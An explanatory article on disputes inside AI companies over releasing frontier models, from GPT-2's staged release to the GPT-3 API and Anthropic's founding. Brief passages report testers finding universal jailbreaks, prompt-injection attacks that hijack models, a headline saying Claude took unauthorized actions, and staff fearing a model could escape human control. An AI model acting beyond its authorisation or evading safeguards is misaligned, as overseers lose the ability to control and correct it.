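# Release early or hold back: arguments among AI company staff over deploying frontier models

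## Ways of releasing a model, and how internal disputes become known

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), and Google. When one of these companies finishes training a model, its leaders must decide who may use it, how soon, and on what terms. Staff have argued over that choice since at least 2019, when OpenAI at first held back the full version of a text generator called GPT-2.

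Those who want a model out early argue that real use exposes faults that laboratory tests miss. They expect society to cope better with many small steps than with one large jump, and they worry about overhang, meaning capability that builds up unseen or unused and then arrives all at once. They prefer iterative deployment, in which a developer releases a series of gradually stronger models and leaves time for itself and the public to learn from each before the next. A launch also brings in sales and investment, which fund later research.

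Those who want to hold a model back argue that it will reach criminals along with everyone else. They also point to acceleration risk, the chance that a release makes rivals build and ship faster and with less care. They add that a launch date cuts safety testing short. A company that waits too long can still release the model later, but it may be unable to take back a harmful release.

### From training to launch

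The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, divides developing a model into stages. Staff first collect and filter enormous quantities of text, images and other data. Then, in pretraining, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process that data for weeks or months. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numerical settings that turn an input into an output, to reduce its errors. This produces a base model, which holds a great deal of information but is not yet adapted to a particular job.

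Developers shape the base model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples or adjusting its weights towards answers that human raters prefer. They typically alternate between fine-tuning and testing until the results meet their specifications, so the phrase "finished training" is imprecise. Several versions of a model may exist before the public hears of one. Engineers then build the model into a working system, with a chat window, web access, and filters that block harmful requests and replies.

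Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), staff evaluate a model before deployment and check the results against other evidence, such as tests by outside organisations and red teaming, in which human experts try to make the model misbehave or help with harm. OpenAI treats a single measurement of a dangerous ability as a minimum, since users may later find better ways to draw it out. If the remaining risk exceeds the level the company accepts, it does not deploy the model until it has added safeguards.

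*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how government testers in Britain and the United States examined unreleased versions of the safety filters at Anthropic and OpenAI. The testers found flaws including universal jailbreaks, which are general-purpose ways of getting past a model's safeguards, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters. But red teaming has no obvious stopping point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* collects developers' own figures for one kind of attack, in which hidden instructions hijack a model. Success rates fell between May 2024 and August 2025 but were still relatively high at the end. A company that waited until tests found no flaws might never launch. Somebody has to judge whether the remaining flaws are tolerable, and colleagues looking at the same results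 can disagree in good faith.

### Who gets the model

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options for releasing a model from fully closed to fully open. More open releases make a system easier for outsiders to study but harder for its developer to control. Six forms of access cover most of the launches that companies have argued about.

| Form of access | Who gains access | What the developer learns | Can the developer undo it? |
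|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The company's staff and its own automated systems | How the model performs in the company's work; little about how strangers would use it | Yes |
| Chosen partners | Firms, agencies or researchers that the company picks | Expert findings in a few fields, such as security | Mostly, if the model stays on the company's servers |
| Waitlist | Applicants, whom the company admits in batches | How use and abuse change as numbers grow | Yes; the company can also slow or stop admissions |
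| API | Customers who connect their own software to the model | What people build, and which requests look dangerous | The company can end access but cannot recover past outputs |
| Public app | Anyone who can open the app or website | The widest range of ordinary use and misuse | As with an API, at a higher cost in users and reputation |
| Open weights | Anyone who can download the model and has the hardware to run it | Outsiders' published research; little about private use | No |

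Other common terms describe the timing or presentation of a launch. In a staged release, a company publishes one system in steps, such as smaller versions first, with a review between steps. A research preview is a public launch that the company describes as a provisional test to gather feedback, though it may be as widely available as any other public app. Withholding means keeping a finished or nearly finished model from the public, temporarily or permanently.

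Companies often use limited release, which gives a model only to chosen partners, so that defenders can prepare before attackers get the same tool. By September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were giving models to selected partners first, as Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Limited release depends on the company keeping control of the weights. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights, and they leaked 12 days later, Solaiman recounts. People also share passwords and screens, and researchers pass files to colleagues. Solaiman still considers selecting who gets access a useful barrier, though not a reliable one.

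With an API (application programming interface), customers' software queries a model that stays on the developer's servers. The developer can log requests, limit their number and ban accounts. This kind of arrangement is usually called structured access, a term that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces to the researcher Toby Shevlane. Developers can still train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this can speed the spread of advanced abilities even from closed models. A company can quickly switch off an API, but a rival will keep the answers it has already collected and will still know that such a model is possible.

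Releasing open weights is the most extreme option, because the developer publishes the model's learned parameters for anyone to run and alter. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual misusers, but copies survive elsewhere. Users can strip out safeguards with further training, and the developer cannot make anyone install a fix. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore puts part of the risk analysis before training, when staff can still change the data, the size of the model and the amount of safety training.

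Open release gives small organisations a model that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build, and it lets outside researchers test the model without asking permission. Closed release leaves power over these systems with the few companies able to make them, which is one of the most common objections to it.

### Training, using and releasing are separate decisions

Arguments about "holding back" often conflate three decisions that a company can make separately: whether to train a model, whether staff should use it for real work, and whether anyone else should have it. Anthropic took a different measure on each in November 2026, as part of what the industry now calls pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast companies develop or release the most advanced models. The company delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO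 reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model in research to make stronger ones. And it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for severe risks, also sets separate rules for building and releasing models. If a model reaches the capability level labelled High, OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whatever its plans for release. In August 2026 the company paused some work on Astra, an unreleased model, after finding that the model posed potentially critical cybersecurity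 risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Internal deployment, in which a developer uses its own model for real work, is the kind of release outsiders most easily overlook. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) restricts the term to systems that only the developer can use. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does privileged work inside a lab, such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can use it too. The broader definition fits the disputes better, because companies often sell the same model their engineers use.

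Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to appear inside companies first, and they see a commercial motive for keeping them there. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a company whose model can do part of their work may gain more from speeding up its own research than from selling access. Keeping the model secret also protects its lead. Something similar has already happened on a modest scale. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic used its Mythos model widely inside the company during the later stages of development and estimated that the preview version made staff four times as productive on average.

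Withholding a model protects the public from people who would misuse it, but not from the dangers of internal use. The company may still be using the model to speed up development of the next generation, with fewer people watching. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that public scrutiny often leads companies to fix visible problems, and that internal use attracts no such scrutiny. The law only partly covers this gap. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and submit quarterly summaries. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) says that whether the European Union's AI Act applies to internal use at all "remains an open question".

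### Who can stop a launch

Several groups inside a company have a say in how and when a model is released. Researchers build the model and measure what it can do. Safety staff test it and propose safeguards, policy staff write usage rules and deal with governments, and product staff prepare the launch and track competitors' release dates. If these groups can't agree, executives usually decide.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. The committee, which the company set up in May 2024, can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns, according to OpenAI (2025). Sam Altman, the chief executive, sat on it at first but left later that year. Directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide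 on safety and security. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained that concession when they let the company restructure, and the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) regards it as the most important of the 20 they secured.

Anthropic follows a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Under earlier versions, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to deploy a model and shared the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, before going ahead. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the third version also requires the board and the trust to give their approval when the company's reason for proceeding rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what other models already pose.

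In practice, executives hold the main power to stop a launch. Directors can overrule executives but depend on them for much of their information. Safety staff can warn and recommend. Anthropic employees can also report breaches of the policy under anti-retaliation rules that Anthropic (2026) publishes alongside it. People who lose the argument can still resign or speak publicly, and much of what outsiders know about these disputes first came out that way.

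### How outsiders hear of the arguments

Official documents are the easiest evidence to find. Companies publish safety frameworks, which set out their commitments, and reports on each model, which list test results. Anthropic's newer Risk Reports also explain why the company went ahead. These documents are good evidence of rules and dates but poor evidence of disagreement, because the people who prevailed approve the text, and an objection that delayed a launch by a month may not appear in it. They contain even less about internal use. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that far less is known about how companies decide on internal use than about external releases.

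Founders and executives fill some of the gap in essays and interviews, often by describing times they held back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The essay came out less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice. Accounts of restraint are hard to check because nobody can observe what an earlier launch would have done. Admissions against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Amodei makes one in his essay when he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

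Current employees sometimes argue under their own names. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, compared a coming surge in AI capability to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and called for a coordinated slowdown, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Such statements may not be typical of staff opinion, because people with strong views are more likely to speak and colleagues who disagree may prefer to keep quiet.

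Departing staff are freer to speak, and some give up money or position to do so. But they may also have lost a contest for influence or be about to start a competing company. Shares in their old employer or a confidentiality agreement can discourage them from criticizing it. Anonymous sources' motives are even harder to judge because readers don't know who they are. A leaked memo is better evidence than a recollection, but the leaker chose to release that memo and not others.

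Books can compare many such accounts, as the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI does, but hindsight weakens them. Someone who recalls in 2025 having had doubts about a 2022 launch already knows how it turned out. Hindsight affects court records less, because lawsuits such as Elon Musk's against OpenAI bring out messages that people wrote at the time without expecting them to be published. However, lawyers on each side choose which evidence to present, and witnesses often have a stake in the outcome.

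All these sources cover disputes more than quiet agreement, and announced models more than models a company never mentioned. At the closed end of Solaiman's range, only a select group inside the developer knows that a system exists. If a company has shelved such a model without disclosing it, no count of withheld models includes it.

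## GPT-2 and staged release, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab, announced GPT-2 but declined to publish it in full. AI researchers usually posted their code and trained models online so that others could check the results and build on them. Shevlane's dissertation *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with people in the field, found that those who tried to change this custom because of risk met resistance. OpenAI met a lot of resistance when it withheld the full GPT-2.

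GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, and was trained only to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent prose. It could also do some translation, summarising and question answering without training for those tasks. About half its samples were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but it often did badly on technical ones, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. Fine-tuning gave users more control. For example, after further training on Amazon reviews, GPT-2 could write a review with a chosen star rating and product category.

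OpenAI's staff feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abusive posts. So they published only the smallest of four versions and withheld the larger ones, along with the training code and data. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, both now at Anthropic, co-wrote the post announcing the decision. The staff called it an experiment and admitted they were "not sure that it is the right decision today". They knew other labs could reproduce the work, but they wanted to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what such models would mean.

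### Four releases in nine months

In the February post, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It began calling the approach "staged release" in May, when it published the next larger version of the model.

| Date (2019) | Parameters | Published alongside the model | What OpenAI weighed or checked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A paper and code for generating text | Its own samples and a list of likely misuses |
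| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a simple detector | Ease of producing coherent text, signs of real use, and how soon others would publish similar models |
| 20 August | 774 million | A technical report and a template agreement for sharing models | Early findings from outside partners, and talks with groups that had copied GPT-2 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report | Further studies of credibility, extremist use and detection |

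The August date comes from OpenAI's *GPT-2: 6-month follow-up* (2019) and the November one from Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). OpenAI's early posts give slightly lower parameter counts of 117, 345 and 762 million for the three smaller models.

Between release stages, OpenAI gave four universities and institutes access to the larger models. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard agreement. Partners had to report every four weeks and submit manuscripts to OpenAI 30 days before sending them to a publisher. They also needed OpenAI's approval to publish, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. Such terms give the developer some power over the people checking its work. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board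 choose who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing it for publicising unflattering results.

### What the checks found

Solaiman and colleagues divided possible misusers into low-skilled individuals, moderately skilled programmers who might build a spam tool, and well-resourced groups such as state-backed hackers. They monitored online forums used by the first two groups and found discussion of misusing GPT-2 but no working tools. The discussion had declined by mid-May. Most of it seemed to follow the press coverage, and the people involved understood little about machine learning. The researchers could not monitor the well-resourced groups this way, and they knew that several governments had experimented with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-2: 1.5B release* (2019) reported "no strong evidence of misuse", but this was reassuring mainly about the less skilled groups.

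Many readers found GPT-2's writing credible. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University had the model continue a *New York Times* story, picked the most readable results, and asked people whether they were credible. In one group 72% said yes, compared with 83% for genuine articles, according to figures OpenAI published in August. Kreps and McCain later stopped selecting results by hand and used a ten-point credibility score. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Many participants noticed errors but explained them away because the story sounded plausible.

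OpenAI drew opposite conclusions from this research at different stages. In August, the finding that people believed GPT-2's output made the lab more cautious about releasing models, but in November the small gap between the two largest models made it more willing to publish the last one. Each inference is reasonable on its own. But a staged release can make later releases easier to justify, because at each step the developer has to defend only the additional risk.

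Detection was harder than OpenAI had hoped. A simple detector correctly distinguished human from machine text 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest, where guessing would score 50%. By November OpenAI had a detector that was about 95% accurate on the full model's output, but it had estimated in August that a usable system would need between 99.9% and 99.99%. At 95% accuracy, false alarms can outnumber correct detections. If a platform receives a million posts and GPT-2 wrote 10,000 of them, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of text will catch 9,500 fakes and wrongly flag 49,500 posts by people.

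Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism fine-tuned GPT-2 separately on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writing, then asked each version to name the greatest danger facing the world. The answers mostly reflected the ideology each version was fine-tuned on and used its vocabulary. An existing detector missed most of this text but almost never mistook human writing for machine writing, so the researchers thought that even one or two flagged posts in a hundred could justify suspicion of an account or network.

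### The misuse argument and the replications

OpenAI's case for withholding GPT-2 was roughly that the model would make deception easier, that a delay would give people time to prepare, and that nobody else would publish an equivalent model in the meantime.

The research only partly supported the claim about cost. GPT-2 could write propaganda that people believed, but Solaiman and colleagues found that producing convincing messages consistently still took a good deal of human supervision. Writing is also only part of a disinformation campaign. Platforms catch many fake accounts through signals such as shared internet addresses and the timing of posts, which fluent text does not hide.

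The delay produced useful work, including detectors, public datasets and the Cornell and Middlebury studies. But defenders wanted the model too. Rowan Zellers and colleagues, who built a fake-news generator called GROVER, found that it could detect its own output and that of its sister models with 92% accuracy, so they argued that releasing generators helps defenders. OpenAI compromised by publishing samples from the larger models before releasing the models themselves. It is unclear how long a delay would have to be to be useful. Solaiman later estimated that substantial research into social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years.

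OpenAI's staged release depended on nobody else publishing a comparable model first. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced a copy of the full-size model. Leahy's *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) reports about 200 hours of work and €600 to €800 in expenses, on top of free computing time from Google. He planned to publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

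On 13 June Leahy announced that he would not release his model. He had talked for an hour with Clark and two colleagues from OpenAI, and learned that the lab had debated the release internally far more than its post suggested, but he remained undecided. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, then changed his mind. Leahy still agreed with most of his original case for publishing, but he now thought it mattered more that researchers get used to respecting one another's safety concerns before somebody built something truly dangerous.

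Leahy's copy of GPT-2 was also much worse than the original. His *Addendum* (2019) reports that it scored 109 on one test of word prediction, against GPT-2's 8.6 (lower is better). He doubted that it matched even the smallest GPT-2, although he had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI. Withholding it therefore kept little of value from misusers, and he defended the decision as a precedent. The failure suggested that copying GPT-2 from the published description was harder than it looked.

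That obstacle lasted about two more months. Before the end of August, two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 that performed similarly to the original on most tests. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated the computing cost at $50,000 and argued that OpenAI's delay had relied on the model being difficult to reproduce. They had adapted most of their code from GROVER.

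In the August update, OpenAI said it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had released a full-size version. OpenAI's head start had therefore depended on other teams choosing to hold back, as well as on technical difficulty, and one team that disagreed was enough to end it. MIT Technology Review reported at the time that some researchers thought the replications had made the withholding moot. OpenAI still waited until November. It acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, but said it wanted to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

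Leahy went on to co-found EleutherAI, a group that publishes open models. EleutherAI's *Why release a large language model* extends the argument by predicting that the most dangerous 1% of actors would cause more than 99% of the damage, and would obtain language models whatever anyone withheld. Solaiman and colleagues had partly conceded the point when they wrote that staged release would mainly affect people with low or middling skills. There is still a reason to delay if the main worry is low-effort abuse in bulk by people who rely on ready-made tools.

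### The critics' case

Some researchers doubted OpenAI's motives. The lab had given selected news outlets access to a demonstration while refusing the model to academics, and critics asked whether the warnings were a publicity stunt, as Nolan (2025) recounts in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. Others accused it of stoking "mass hysteria", according to The Lowdown's *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (2019). The announcement certainly brought attention, but a stunt seems unlikely because OpenAI then spent nine months negotiating research agreements and publishing results, some of them awkward for its own position.

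Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, made a more substantial case for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). Zhang accepted that society must restrict technologies that cause physical destruction, such as nuclear weapons. He argued that technologies that deceive are different because they lose most of their power once people know what they can do. Stalin's doctored photographs fooled a public that trusted photographs, but almost everyone today has heard of Photoshop. By this reasoning, releasing GPT-2 widely would itself have been a defence. The Cornell results count somewhat against him, since readers who spotted mistakes often believed the story anyway.

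Zhang also argued that researchers could not verify claims about a model they could not run, and that other labs might copy OpenAI's secrecy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, feared that large corporate labs would take the decision as permission to publish less, and that research would turn into an arms race between them. Withholding GPT-2 did fairly little harm to research, because a weaker model was available from the first day and the full one within nine months. The fear about precedent was better founded, given that developers now keep many leading models on their own servers.

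### The dispute over the lesson

Looking back on the decision in 2024, Clark said that someone can foresee a development correctly and still have little chance of predicting when it will come (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Willison noted that training a model of GPT-2's class cost around $20 by then.

OpenAI gave a different explanation in *How we think about safety and alignment* in March 2025. The company wrote that it had once expected artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work, to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, the only way to prepare was to practise on present systems by treating them with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and OpenAI gave GPT-2 as an example. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes an earlier wording that called the caution "disproportionate".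 The company now expected steady progress and favoured iterative deployment.

Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, denied that staff had acted on a belief in sudden leaps in AI. He wrote that the launch "was 100% consistent and foreshadowed OpenAI's current philosophy of iterative deployment", Nolan reports. OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one.

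The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. In its February post, OpenAI justified the decision by the risk of misuse and did not mention a sudden leap. It also described the decision as an experiment that might guide later ones, so rehearsal was part of the purpose, but people who expect steady progress can also want to rehearse. Brundage's account simplifies events a little, since OpenAI had not announced a series of steps in February. Mowshowitz defends the 2019 caution, arguing that gradual deployment lets a developer test a model while it can still switch it off. GPT-2 lacked that safeguard, which many later launches had. OpenAI published downloadable weights at every stage, so it could cancel the next release but not withdraw earlier ones.

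Brundage worried more about the burden of proof. He thought the 2025 text treated concerns as alarmist unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and called that "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". In February 2019 nobody had any record of how the public would use a model like GPT-2, so that standard would have required OpenAI to publish it immediately. Requiring proof of safety would have kept the model closed indefinitely, because OpenAI could not see what the most capable misusers were doing.

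## Selling access to GPT-3, and the departures that founded Anthropic, 2020–2021

In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an API instead of publishing the model's weights. By the end of that year, several people who had built GPT-3 were leaving to start a rival company, Anthropic. Outsiders often say they left in protest against the sales. Dario Amodei, who led the group, denies this, though he had strong views on how much selling an AI company should do.

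### Why OpenAI needed money

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded mainly by Elon Musk, who left the board in 2018. Sam Altman testified in May 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against the company, that the departure had raised questions about whether OpenAI could still attract funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

OpenAI's costs were about to climb. Researchers at the software company Salesforce had put the cost of training GPT-2 at $250,000. OpenAI's researchers had since found what they called scaling laws, which relate a language model's performance to its number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. These laws gave OpenAI a reason to build a much larger model. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2, and Shevlane cites estimates that training it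 also took over 100 times as much computation.

In March 2019 OpenAI set up what it called a capped-profit company, controlled by the nonprofit. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their stake for the first investors, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July, hoping to make money, and also supplied the hardware OpenAI wanted. In May 2020 Microsoft announced that it had built a supercomputer for OpenAI that ranked among the five most powerful in the world, as TechTalks reported.

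### From research tool to product

The API began as an internal tool. An OpenAI employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron dated it to about January 2020, when researchers wanted an easy way for colleagues to try the lab's larger models. The lab learned more about a model when more people used it. Staff soon thought the tool might be good enough to sell. Cameron said the Microsoft agreement gave them "a slight incentive to try and make some money", and that showing Microsoft they could do so helped the relationship.

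OpenAI opened the API to a limited group of customers on 11 June 2020. *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* (Vanian, 2020) described it as the lab's first step into the corporate world. Customers sent text to GPT-3, which continued it. They could often get it to do a task, such as translating a word or correcting grammar, by including a couple of examples in the prompt, with no further training. Reddit and the study app Quizlet were among the first users.

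OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access to GPT-3 instead of publishing it. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The model was so expensive to run that few organisations except large companies could have used a published copy, whereas small organisations could use it through an API. OpenAI could also respond to misuse by limiting or ending access.

The point about small companies explains why OpenAI offered an API, but not why it withheld the weights, since it could have published GPT-3 and also sold a hosted version. The other two reasons do explain the withholding, because a company cannot charge much for a model that anyone can download and resell, and it cannot police copies on other people's machines.

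Staff reviewed every application before it went live. They asked who would use it, how risky it was, and how freely people could generate text with it. They worried most about products that let anyone produce large amounts of text from any prompt, and preferred products that limited output length, filtered outputs, or had a person check them. They promised to end access for harassment, spam, radicalisation and astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign).

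Shevlane considers selling access to GPT-3 more precise than the staged release of GPT-2. OpenAI could refuse one dangerous use without withholding the whole model, and it could change its rules as it learned. Academics could study GPT-3 without OpenAI having to trust them with a copy, although the lab admitted very few at first and had tens of thousands of applicants. A second employee, whom Shevlane calls Robin, argued that a lab that spends millions on a model and then uploads the weights loses its only chance to shape how people use it.

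That strategy works only while nobody publishes an equivalent model. Two master's students had copied GPT-2 within months, but GPT-3 cost too much to train for most people who might have tried. The controls were also imperfect. In 2021 players of a text game that the startup Latitude had built on the API generated sexual material about children, and OpenAI began developing automated filters. SuperSummary's study guide to *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao's 2025 history of OpenAI, covers the episode.

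On 22 September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products. Microsoft called the licence exclusive. OpenAI did not use that word in its announcement, and assured existing and future API customers that nothing would change for them. Other companies could still send queries to GPT-3, but only Microsoft had access to the underlying model. OpenAI had thus given its largest investor a kind of access that it had judged too risky to give the public. Licensing the model to Microsoft was compatible with withholding it from the public, because a licence to one large company is far easier to supervise than a public download. But Microsoft obtained the licence because of a commercial partnership, and OpenAI's announcement did not mention a safety review.

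Shevlane acknowledges that the API may have started as a business plan, with protection against misuse as an added benefit. Both aims required control over access, so OpenAI's choice of an API does not show which mattered more to its leaders.

The two aims conflicted over publicity. Cameron said that researchers had delayed the GPT-3 paper by months, partly out of concern about artificial general intelligence, and had then deliberately written "a really big, dull paper" that showed little of what the model could do. They posted it in May 2020 without an announcement on OpenAI's blog. But a product needs publicity, and the API attracted plenty. Google searches for GPT-3 peaked in the week of 19 July, nearly two months after the paper. The most widely shared Twitter posts showed early users getting the model to write working software. If the researchers hoped to avoid alerting competitors,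 the launch undid much of their effort within weeks.

### The commercial runway argument

OpenAI's first reason for the API was commercial runway, the income and investment that pay for later research. OpenAI called commercial products "one of the ways to make sure we have enough funding to succeed". Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers can learn to make the most advanced models safe only by working on such models.
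2. Those models cost more to build than donors will give.
3. Customers and investors will cover the cost, but only if the lab has products to sell.
4. A lab that wants to do this safety work must therefore release products.

The first premise has some merit. Amodei's safety researchers wanted to train models on human feedback, and he told Hao in 2019 that they needed a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. GPT-1 was too weak. But plenty of useful safety research does not need the largest model. The Cornell and Middlebury researchers learned a good deal about propaganda from GPT-2, including its smaller versions.

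Musk's departure supports the second premise, because losing one donor had left OpenAI's finances in doubt. The third was not strictly true in 2021, when Anthropic raised $124 million without a product to sell. But that was about an eighth of what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and Anthropic later built a large business. Amodei explained why in a Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), saying that a developer of such expensive models has to be a company with a business model. He had led the departures from OpenAI, but he came to accept most of the argument it had used to defend the API.

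The argument also assumes that the lab will spend enough of the money on safety and remain free to delay a launch, though OpenAI did not state either assumption explicitly. Critics especially doubt the second, because they expect customers and investors to set the schedule. A company that has promised growth and ordered computers it plans to pay for with future sales loses money whenever it waits, and its customers can switch to a rival with a newer model. It also hires people to ship products, and they gain influence over decisions that researchers used to make.

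More revenue can also make the problem worse. If a lab spends its earnings on a model 100 times larger, it will need even more money for the next one and will have a more dangerous system to make safe.

OpenAI faced fairly mild pressure in 2020. Cameron mentioned an incentive to please Microsoft but no order from it. According to SuperSummary, OpenAI's leaders then took the API's success as a sign to push harder to sell larger models, and in 2021 they launched Codex, a code-writing model, with Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub. This fits the critics' prediction, but it could equally mean that the leaders liked what they had learned from the API.

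Amodei's answer is to choose customers carefully. In the Bloomberg interview, he said that when a company's business conflicts with its values, "either you betray your own values or you become irrelevant." He believes selling to businesses creates fewer such conflicts than competing for consumers' attention, but it has not removed them. Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026) reported that Amodei himself has difficulty balancing safety with commercial pressure.

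Donors can exert pressure too, because a lab funded by gifts depends on the patience of a few rich people. Musk had also been paying the rent on OpenAI's offices, and stopped in 2020. The critics are right that selling products makes a lab dependent on the market and less free to wait, but a nonprofit without a secure endowment may not have much of that freedom either.

### Who wanted to slow the launch

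According to SuperSummary's summary of Hao's account, OpenAI's safety staff objected to the API before it launched. GPT-3 wrote code so well that they feared a later model might one day rewrite its own code and escape human control. OpenAI released the API anyway. The safety staff kept asking for tighter controls, and executives mostly overruled them.

That fear was misplaced for GPT-3, because the API returned text and the model's weights didn't change unless a person changed them. But the staff had correctly picked out writing code as the ability that would matter most. It was what impressed early users, and it became the basis of OpenAI's next commercial model.

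Hao writes that Amodei urged OpenAI to scale up its language models as fast as possible without releasing them immediately, and that he wanted to use all ten thousand chips in Microsoft's new supercomputer on a single model. Some colleagues preferred to increase the size gradually. Hao's chapter *Gods and Demons* (2025) describes his view as speeding up the development of AI while slowing its adoption. The aim was for OpenAI to get far enough ahead to have time to make each model safe before anyone else caught up.

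A plan to build models quickly and release them slowly creates an overhang and is very expensive. Amodei's giant model needed Microsoft's computers, and OpenAI's debt to Microsoft was one of the reasons to sell the result. People who had wanted the largest possible model could not easily object when the company then needed income.

Connor Leahy, the student who had withheld his copy of GPT-2, thought building GPT-3 had been the mistake. He told Shevlane that researchers had widely considered scaling silly until OpenAI proved them wrong, and that their doubt had usefully slowed the field. He called it potentially "one of the most dangerous things anyone has done, ever". On that view, stricter limits on API access would have made little difference, since other labs could already see from the published paper what scale could do.

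### The departures

OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December 2020 that Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving. It said he and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a forum post from the time, quotes Altman wishing Amodei "and his co-founders all the best in their new project".

His sister Daniela Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy, left too. Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) counts seven former OpenAI leaders as Anthropic's founders. Besides the Amodeis, they were Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper; Jack Clark, who had headed the policy team; Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had worked on the scaling laws; and Chris Olah, who studied the inner workings of neural networks. Higher counts also include early employees.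 AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reported that at least nine people from OpenAI had joined the Amodeis by June 2021.

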